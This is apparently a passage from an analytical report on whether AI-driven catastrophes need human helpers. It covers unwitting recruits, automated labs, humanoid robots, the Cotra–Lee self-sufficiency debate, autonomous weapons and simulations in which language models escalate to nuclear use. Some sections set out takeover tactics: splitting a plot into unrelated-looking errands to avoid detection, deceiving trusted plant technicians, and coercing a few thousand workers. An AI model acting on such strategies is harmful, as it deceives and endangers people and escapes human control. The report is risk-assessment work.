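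Courts can find it hard to establish what a helper knew. In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart tried three Ukrainian men over two parcels containing GPS trackers, which they had sent by courier from Germany to Ukraine. ABC Color's *Tribunal alemán condena a ucraniano por haber espiado para Rusia* (2026) reports that, according to the court, the Russian clients wanted to look for opportunities for sabotage. The court found no proof that the defendants knew of any plan to send firebombs later. It convicted the man who had organised the shipment because he must have known that the trackers could be used to scout targets, according to Associated Press' *Ukrainian convicted of espionage in Germany gets prison* (2026). It acquitted the two who had passed the parcels along. All three had helped to move the same parcels, and their guilt depended on what they understood, though the acquittals don't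 prove that the other two knew nothing.

Lavrynovych knew that he was starting fires. If an AI had hired him and his fires had been one step in a scheme that killed millions, he would have intended the arson, but nobody would have intended the deaths. The intent claim would therefore be true only of the fires.

### How many helpers can keep quiet?

Each additional helper gives a plot another chance to fail. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that people decide independently whether to report something suspicious and that a single report exposes the plot.

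| Invented plot | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|
| 10 helpers, each 1% likely to report | 90% |
| 10 helpers, each 5% likely to report | 60% |
| 50 helpers, each 5% likely to report | 8% |
| 10 helpers, each 5% likely to report, found after 190 people refused, each 1% likely to report | 9% |
| 1 specialist found after 19 others refused, all 20 of them 20% likely to report | 1% |

Recruiters have to approach more people than they hire, and those who refuse can also expose the plot. The ten-helper plot would probably stay secret if nobody refused, but with 190 refusals it would almost certainly be exposed, even though each person who refuses is quite unlikely to report it. The plot with the specialist involves far fewer people, but they are much more suspicious.

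This result depends heavily on the assumption that one report is enough to expose the plot. Somebody who complains about an odd errand may never reach an official who could connect it with nine others. If only one report in ten led to anything, the plot with 190 refusals would stay secret about 79% of the time instead of 9%. An AI would therefore benefit from splitting the work into pieces that look unrelated.

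Russia's handlers seem to keep their recruits apart from one another. The abstract of Schuurman's article *Russia's low-level agents* describes networks that work this way, but adds that Russian officers were inconsistent about secrecy, which makes it harder for Moscow to deny involvement. More than a third of the 145 recruits studied in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) took part in several operations, so catching one of them could help investigators with other cases. An AI might be more careful than a human handler, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face left investigators a long written record.

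A plot can also fail even if it stays secret. If each of ten helpers had an 80% chance of doing the job properly, all ten would succeed only about 11% of the time. The AI could replace anyone who failed, but it would have to approach more people.

The difficulty of recruiting specialists matters most for weapons that could kill millions. Most of the beginners in Active Site's trial failed, so an AI that needed laboratory work would probably have to recruit trained people. There are few of them, and many have passed background checks.

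Specialists can still be wrong about the purpose of their work, as most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat programme were. But the Soviet state employed those researchers, gave them laboratories and could punish them for talking. An AI would have to mislead specialists without that authority, or deceive the people in charge of an institution that had it.

An AI could also avoid recruiting anyone by deceiving people who already have the access it needs. A technician at a chemical plant, for example, has passed the employer's checks, can operate the valves and is used to taking instructions from a computer. He doesn't have to be greedy, gullible or ideologically committed, and his part in the plan may look like ordinary work. This is a more serious problem for the critics than the market in $25 errands, because vetting keeps strangers away from dangerous equipment but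 doesn't stop a trusted employee from acting on false information.

One such deception would probably not kill enough people to count as a catastrophe. The AI would have to repeat it at many sites before the first disaster alerted people at the others, or find a place where a single action could do far more damage. An AI that wanted to survive without humanity would need far more help, because people would have to keep its power stations and factories running until machines could do that work.

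## When could robots and automated laboratories replace human hands?

An AI with suitable machines would not have to hire, deceive or threaten anybody. How capable the machines must be depends on the AI's task, and debates about robots often conflate two thresholds. The lower threshold is enough automation to carry out one lethal act. The higher one is enough for the AI to outlast humanity, which is the fourth capability on RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction.

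An AI needs to meet only the lower threshold if it is indifferent to its own survival or fails to foresee that it depends on people. A robot that opens the valve at the chemical plant doesn't have to build another robot, or even work the next day. Some machines, such as motorised valves and armed drones, already meet this threshold. Robots can't run a chip factory, which is a good reason to doubt that AI could replace humanity soon, but little reason to think that a smaller disaster would need human hands.

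The lower threshold also varies with the kind of disaster. Turning a valve takes one movement, whereas making a pathogen takes weeks of the kind of work most of Active Site's beginners failed at. Automated laboratories provide the best evidence on whether machines could take over that work.

### A laboratory that takes orders from GPT-5

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that combines automated equipment with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiments. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely. In February 2026 OpenAI and the Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project that combined the two. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the companies connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory and had it look for a cheaper way to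 make proteins without growing living cells.

GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each mixture produced, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds in six months, the cost of a fluorescent protein that laboratories use as a standard test had fallen to $422 a gram, compared with the previous best published figure of $698. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports 29,527 different mixtures, while OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000.

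According to the preprint's abstract, people mostly just prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. The rest of the preprint describes a good deal more human work than that:

| Part of the work | What the machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing | Chose the protein, the measure of success and the limits |
| Design | GPT-5 designed the mixtures | Wrote software that rejected designs the robots couldn't carry out |
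| Ingredients | GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additions | Decided which to buy, and prepared and loaded them |
| Bench work | Robots dispensed, incubated and measured | Retested some of the best mixtures by hand |
| Problems | GPT-5 noted that repeated tests gave inconsistent results | Adjusted the stock solutions and improved the raw materials |

It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, points out that the biggest improvement came in the same round that the team improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set that record, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But the model had proposed one of his main savings, a cheaper substitute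 for an expensive ingredient, before anyone showed it his paper.

GPT-5 was reliable at the design work, and only two of its 480 plates turned out to have fundamental flaws. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that it once tried to fit in so many ingredients that it set the amount of water below zero, and that the technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway. The technicians' job was to make the project work, and people in that position may not be the best judges of whether it should go ahead.

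The task suited robots unusually well because it involved repeating the same few operations thousands of times. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a cloud laboratory is probably more trouble than it is worth for a one-off procedure with few repetitions. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tested only one protein, and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators to handle practical details.

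### Jams, repairs and permission

Other laboratories run for hours without anyone in the room, but they still need people when something goes wrong. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots make and test new materials through the night. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and an alert wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

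The A-Lab also shows why claims of autonomy deserve caution. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials by itself within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. However quickly a laboratory works, its results still have to be checked, and so far people do most of the checking.

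A stranger can't just log in to a cloud laboratory and start work. By the sceptical essay's count, only a handful of commercial cloud laboratories existed in early 2026. RAND counted 15 cloud laboratory organisations in 2025, but according to the essay, most of them serve only their owners. Contracts with one commercial laboratory reportedly started above $250,000 a year. Each commercial provider uses its own software, helps customers adapt their procedures to it, and asks what the work is for.

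That conversation may be a temporary obstacle. At a demonstration in February 2026, Ginkgo let conference visitors type requests in ordinary language, and by the afternoon its robots were running dozens of experiments. The company now also sells a service that lets scientists submit an experiment, get a price and have the work done remotely. Companies that want more customers have a reason to ask them fewer questions. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes cloud laboratories as a challenge for export controls, and *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that automation that makes work easier for honest researchers also makes misuse easier.

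Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, compares the state of his laboratory to that of Waymo's self-driving cars five years earlier. If he is right, machines will take over much more of the work within a few years, but an AI could benefit well before they do all of it. Without automation, the AI would have to recruit trained people, who might recognise what they were making. In an automated laboratory, it would still need someone to fill trays and clear jams, but that person may be serving many projects without knowing the purpose of any, and would be much less likely to notice a problem.

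The laboratory's managers would still have some protection. They decide which materials to stock, can reject an order, and have a record of every run. Anything dangerous the machines made would also still be inside the building.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Laboratory robots stay where they are installed. To operate without human help in places built for people, an AI would need machines that can climb stairs, open doors and use tools, so forecasters pay particular attention to humanoid robots.

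Estimates of the number of humanoid robots differ because researchers count different machines. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives about 7,000 for 2025, counting only those taller than 140 cm. Omdia, a research firm cited by Fortune (2026), estimates that year's shipments at more than 13,000, including more than 5,000 each from the Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree and at most a few hundred each from Tesla and Figure AI.

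Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 were shipped in the first half of the year. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for all of 2026. Forecasts for 2030 range from about 500,000 a year (Smart Analytics Global, a research firm) to 1.2 million (Bank of America).

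Most of these robots aren't replacing workers. Counterpoint finds that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. But WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes the founder of Smart Analytics Global as saying that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. Some of the gap may come from how the two firms label uses, since a robot rented out to dance at events could count as either entertainment or commerce.

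Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, says in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers of them in their plants. By comparison, factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots that year.

Many humanoid robots also still need a person to steer them remotely. This makes them less likely to replace workers soon, but it is less reassuring about whether an AI could use one for a single lethal act. If a person can steer a robot over a network connection, a capable enough AI that gained access to the connection might be able to steer it too.

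### Cotra against Lee

The most useful concept for the higher threshold is self-sufficient AI, which Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed in January 2026. A set of AI systems is self-sufficient if it and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support it could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. Software alone wouldn't meet this definition, however capable it was, because an AI that relied on people to build and repair power stations might lose its electricity before it could make enough robots to replace them.

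In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who doubts that an AI could raise an army in secret, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgements, not the output of a model, so the reasons behind them matter more than the numbers.

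**Hands and touch.** Cotra suspects that humanoids aren't very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, as was once true of self-driving cars. In that case, better AI could make existing bodies useful almost at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and human hands are full of touch sensors. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, adds the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that could record the signals a hand relies on, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could make up for this with different sensors, much as self-driving cars use lidar (laser ranging) because cameras are worse than eyes.

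Robots may not need to match the human hand. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

**Repairs.** Lee's argument about repairs seems stronger. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A business could employ mechanics to fix such robots, but a self-sufficient AI would need other robots to do it. If they broke down often enough, the robots could spend all their time repairing each other.

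**Scale.** Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable humanoids. Cotra asks whether, once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough, we should simply extrapolate production growth, as people do for solar panels. Current figures allow a rough extrapolation. If manufacturers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would ship 800,000 in 2030, which is within the range of the forecasts, and would have made about 100 million in total by the end of 2036.

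So the number of robots alone doesn't rule out Cotra's date. But the calculation assumes that output keeps doubling for six years after those forecasts end. It also counts every robot ever made toward a workforce that could run a mine, including broken robots and ones that greet visitors at theme parks.

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. An AI might inherit the equipment without that tacit knowledge.

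Cotra replies that companies might already have trained AI on those tasks, because automating them would be profitable, or that the AI might be able to work out an unfamiliar task by reading the textbooks, doing it badly and improving. Lee isn't sure automation would be profitable, since a factory with no workers might not produce chips much faster. Cotra and Collier answer that the main benefit would be building more factories, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply and trained staff are scarce.

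Collier asks about jobs further up the supply chain, such as mining and logistics, where there may be less reason to automate each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many such jobs at about the same time, as language models did with essay writing, coding and conversation. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a task, and to pay somebody to do the rest.

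This is probably Lee's best argument against a date within ten years. Companies automate to save money, and they would save very little by replacing the last person who carries parts to a machine or crawls under a building to connect a cable. Cotra's definition requires machines to replace that person too. Competition can therefore produce an economy that still needs people, though very few. Unlike companies, an AI that wanted to survive without people would have a reason to replace those last workers, but it would first need enough control over the economy to do so.

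Cotra also expects the AI industry to adopt new automation within a couple of years of its becoming possible. Lee doubts this from experience. Six years before the debate, he wrote that delivery robots from a company called Starship seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked and didn't seem to need a major breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. This example shows how slow a low-margin business can be, but chip-making is far more profitable and may move faster.

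### How many people would an AI need?

Cotra accepts that full self-sufficiency would come late, and she thinks weaker milestones may be more useful for policy. She would like researchers to map every step that keeps AI running, from quartz mines to data centres, work out how many people each one needs, and track the total over time. She guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute this.

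Tens of millions of people are about 1% of humanity or less, so an AI that depended on them, and on whoever provides their food and medical care, could still do without most other people.

Cotra argues that if the number of people needed fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with a small group that it had coerced or that had willingly changed sides. No AI could secretly win over the workforce of several industries, and if it tried to force tens of millions of people to work, they could strike, sabotage the machines or leave. A few thousand people would fit in one guarded town. Some might join for money or a promise of safety, and the AI would not need to keep anyone else alive.

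Lee doubts that the number can fall that far. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the machine there needs help, and similar jobs are scattered across the world. He thinks these jobs would require far more than thousands of people, possibly tens of millions. Even a thousand people would be much harder to control if they were spread across hundreds of sites than if they were all in one place.

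The answer also depends on how long the AI has to last. It would need mines and chip factories to keep growing for centuries, but it could get through its first few years on existing chips if it had power, cooling and repairs. Cotra suggests that at first it could make itself more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. An AI might therefore be able to survive the loss of most people some time before it met her full definition, if it could use those years to build what it still lacked.

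Lee and Cotra agree that a decade or more before robots can do everything, AI may be able to run a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly. Lee hopes people wouldn't accept this.

### The industrial explosion

Something like that arrangement is the first of three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough and don't hold with much confidence. They consider what might happen to physical production once AI can do people's mental work:

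1. AI directs human workers. It gives each one advice in real time and plans whole factories better than managers can. Together with office workers moving into manual jobs, this might raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots. The number of robots might at first double in about a year.
3. Very small machines do the building. In the limit, the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

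The one-year estimate rests on two calculations. In the first, Forethought compares what American manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. The ratio is about 2.6 to 5.4, so manufacturers could produce enough to duplicate their buildings and equipment in roughly two years. Forethought then shortens this to a year or less, assuming that robots would work day and night and that AI would manage them very well.

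The second calculation starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does any manual job as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour would be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year, and would pay for itself in five months. The time and expense of building new factories would raise the payback time to between one and two years, and cheap AI planning would lower it to about one year.

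Both calculations assume that robots can do all the physical work and last long enough to repay their cost, which Lee disputes. They suggest how fast growth might be once robots can do this, but not when that will happen. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years. Some of the arithmetic is also optimistic, since most of what manufacturers produce is not machinery for making more machinery.

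The first stage matters most for the hands claim because it needs only better software, so it would probably arrive before the others. Millions of people would get used to following instructions from an AI whose overall plan they couldn't see. People would still carry out every physical step, but they would be in the same position as the technician who opens a valve because a computer reported that the line was empty.

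### Could an AI skip the robots?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, thinks a superintelligence wouldn't wait for robots or automated laboratories. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that it could design molecules that assemble themselves into microscopic machines, have ordinary companies make the ingredients, and pay or persuade someone who doesn't know the purpose to combine them. Those machines would then build better ones from common elements. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do and doesn't predict that it would choose this method.

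If he is right, the two thresholds almost coincide, because the same technology could kill everyone and replace human industry. The forecasts about humanoid robots would then hardly matter. A catastrophe would still require human hands, but that would be little reassurance if one person could do the mixing.

Bacteria are the best evidence that very small machines that copy themselves are physically possible. They are microscopic, they build copies of themselves from simple materials, and some can double in number within hours. Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast such machines might multiply. But knowing that bacteria exist isn't enough to design a different sort of machine, and bacteria evolved through billions of years of trial and error.

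The main objection is that the design would take a long series of slow experiments that people would have to carry out. Lee has made this argument before, against Nick Bostrom. In the Asterisk debate, he accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably figure something out, but he thinks it might need a new kind of technology that took decades to develop. Cotra finds it hard to give the microscopic route a very low probability, but when she describes it, she imagines AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in a laboratory. Forethought places very small machines last for a similar reason, because some research may have to wait for more physical equipment. It allows that AI might develop these machines sooner.

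The Ginkgo project shows on a small scale why experiments are hard to avoid. The cheapest mixture produced about ten times as much protein in a test tube as in the smallest wells, probably because of differences in shape and oxygen supply. If performance depends that much on the container, an entirely new machine designed from theory alone may not work the first time. But GPT-5, which is far from a superintelligence, proposed one of the important savings before the robots had tried the ingredients involved. A much better designer might need far fewer tests. Nobody knows how many fewer, and most of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is about that number.

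Better laboratories would weaken only half of the objection, because they could remove the AI's need for people to do the experiments, but the experiments would still take time. Ginkgo's robots left each batch to react for about 20 hours, and a more capable model would have had to wait just as long. An AI that needed thousands of tests would spend months sending unexplained designs to a company that could read them, unless it secretly controlled its own laboratory.

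## Can disaster follow when people hand over decisions without meaning harm?

An AI would not need unwitting helpers or its own robots if people had already put it in charge of something lethal. Armies have ordinary reasons to do this, since a machine reacts faster than a soldier, keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link, and never needs rescuing. Critics of AI doom scenarios answer that people can refuse to hand over control, so it matters what governments have already handed over and how carefully they did it.

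### Weapons that choose their own targets

Once someone switches on a lethal autonomous weapon, it can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the weapon relies on its sensors and on target characteristics that people defined in advance. The person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

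By this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke mention the homing torpedoes of the Second World War and the automatic guns that dozens of countries use to defend their warships against missiles. Those guns cause little controversy because they mostly fire at missiles over open water. The current dispute is about weapons that search for people, or for vehicles with people in them, in places where civilians may also be present. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what the term "autonomous weapons" means.

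The most famous reported case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a panel of United Nations experts wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones the year before to hunt down retreating soldiers. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and said that such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody, and it published no evidence that the drones had chosen their own targets. Many newspapers nevertheless took the report to mean that a robot had killed a person without human direction for the first time. The manufacturer said that the drone couldn't attack unless an operator gave the command.

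In Ukraine, both sides jam each other's drones, so manufacturers have added software that takes over for the last part of the flight. Typically a pilot picks the target on a screen and the drone keeps following it after the link breaks, so only the steering is automatic. Some companies claim to have gone further. In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout told a journalist that the drone had carried out attacks without human control on a small scale. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because a video of an exploding vehicle looks the same whether a person or software picked the target. According to A News, public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

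If a weapon did find and kill soldiers by itself, nobody had to carry out the strike, but the commander who released the weapon still wanted enemy soldiers dead. Autonomous weapons therefore weaken the claim that AI-enabled catastrophes require people to carry out the harm more than the claim that they require people to intend it. The word "misuse" is also awkward here, because if it covers every case of a person knowingly using AI to do harm, it covers a lawful attack on an enemy tank, which few people would call misuse.

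Such strikes fall far short of a catastrophe. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle, who works on arms for the organisation, speaks of "existential dangers". Maas and colleagues are more sceptical. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people in several regions within a few years, and they think drone swarms are unlikely to cause one soon because existing weapons of mass destruction kill more cheaply. Production limits drone swarms less now than when they wrote, because most of the growth in drone production during the war in Ukraine came later, and Ukraine's government says the country now makes millions of drones a year. But a government that released enough small drones to kill a million people would almost certainly intend to kill on that scale, so this scenario supports the critics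 who say that people are the danger.

Autonomous weapons could start a war that neither side ordered, without anyone misusing them. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9%. An automatic five-second halt in one important market helped end the fall, and prices recovered most of the loss within minutes. Two rival armies' autonomous weapons could set each other off in a similar way, each responding to what looked like an attack, but nobody has the authority to halt both armies. No war is known to have started like this, and after most border clashes leaders would have hours or days to calm down. They would have much less time if the clash seemed to threaten their nuclear forces.

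### What governments have agreed

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last substantially revised in January 2023. It allows them, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before the military develops and fields them. "Appropriate" is a loose standard, and a general might meet it by thinking carefully about when to release a swarm, without looking at any of its targets.

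American officials are preparing for AI to have more autonomy in military targeting. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters saw the document and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which NDTV published. A person now initiates each action, but the drafters foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and say the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply may be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing current systems rather than possible future ones.

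Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy's wording may have changed since then. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command and that, two months later, officials set deadlines for firming up the plan.

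Most countries want binding international rules on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. But the negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few states could block an agreement.

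LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November to prevent tighter limits, and that the United States did not support binding rules either. Ukraine was among the countries that favoured a protocol or would have accepted one, although its army has more use for such weapons than most. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the delegates gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The experts can build on a list of elements for such an instrument that they agreed by consensus in September, as Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports.

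### The officer who doubted the computer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He told them it was false, and he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

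Petrov later explained that he had not been sure. He thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The system was also new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Apart from the radar, his reasons came from knowledge about Americans and unreliable machinery that nobody had built into the system. An AI might reason the same way if its designers gave it that knowledge. A person is still useful because he is likely to make different mistakes from the machine's, so both would have to be wrong at once for a false alarm to lead to disaster.

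Petrov could not launch anything himself, though the story is often told as if he could, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. He said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he believed that someone else on the same shift would have reported an attack.

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea.

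These pledges cover the decision to launch but not the information leaders base it on. If Petrov had believed the computer, and his superiors had believed Petrov and fired, the Soviet Union would still have kept such a pledge. Maas and colleagues therefore look at AI used in, around or against nuclear forces, which they consider much more likely than drone swarms to lead to a global catastrophe. For instance, AI might misread a radar signal or make a rival's submarines easier to find, as in the earlier example of structural risk.

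### Language models playing presidents

Researchers have used simulations to study how language models would behave in a nuclear crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of a single model in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 turns. They ran 150 simulations with five models, all now obsolete. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7%, once giving the reason, "We have it! Let's use it."

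Payne (2026) reports far more dramatic results in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on those of the early Cold War, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

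At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys a country. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents. No model made a concession, even when losing.

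Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It rarely used them in games without a deadline and lost every one of those games, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won 75%. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Payne's game does not show that a model advising a real president would recommend nuclear war 95% of the time. In the game, the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Some models were also told that the opportunity might not come again. A real leader who uses a nuclear weapon also has to think about allies, voters, generals who may refuse, and their own children. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

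Jensen and colleagues got much calmer answers by asking different questions. They gave eight models multiple-choice problems, more than half of them about escalation, and had each model answer every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the answers about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models chose to threaten nuclear use 8 to 22% of the time.

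The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, whereas Payne counts whole games, in which two players each made about 16 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of such games would include at least one. The remaining gap probably comes from the rules of the game and from crises that worsened over time. Even a low rate per decision can therefore add up to a large risk when an adviser has to get through a long crisis.

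None of the studies shows what a military's own system would do, with its own instructions, data and safeguards. Jensen and colleagues also didn't put their problems to human experts, so nobody can say whether the models were more warlike than people would have been. The most useful finding for real commands may be that the models were inconsistent, so a general who asked the same question twice might get opposite advice. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation problems, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

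### In charge but not deciding

Governments usually promise to keep a human in the loop. The protection this gives depends on whether the human has the time, information and nerve to disagree with the machine.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew, who were trying to protect their own side, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

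Deference like this is often reasonable for the operator. Someone who has seen a system give 999 correct warnings has good grounds for believing the next one. If he rejects a true warning, his comrades may die and he will have to explain himself, whereas if he believes a false one, he has followed procedure. A heavy workload also encourages deference. An officer who must approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than 30 seconds for each, which is too little time to investigate.

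Prompt Media describes the danger that operators will approve a computer's recommendations automatically, and discusses two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, which suggest targets in Gaza. People approve the attacks, so the systems are not autonomous weapons, but that approval may be a weak check. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender picked out. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account and said its analysts must check targets independently.

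A military could measure how much its operators decide for themselves by inserting machine recommendations that are known to be wrong and counting how many the operators reject. Airport security services run a similar test when they project pictures of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. A high approval rate alone wouldn't reveal much, since operators might approve most recommendations because they are careless or because the recommendations are usually right.

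This matters most in nuclear command. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach Washington, and one from a nearby submarine much less, so after the military had assessed the warning, a president might have ten minutes or fewer to respond. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders could come to rely on AI advisers and carry out their proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would leave the AI effectively in charge. Payne's results suggest that the deadline that makes a president rely on an AI adviser might also make the adviser more aggressive, if those results carry over to real systems at all.

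A president who launched because of a false warning would intend to kill millions of people, so in a sense the intent claim would be true. But he would believe he was retaliating, and he would have used AI only to find out whether he was under attack. He would resemble the deceived technician at the chemical plant, except that he would know what his order would do.

### Many reasonable steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through current trends and ordinary incentives, without any hostile AI or single transformative advance. Unlike a nuclear launch, this catastrophe would involve no single decision that somebody could refuse to make.

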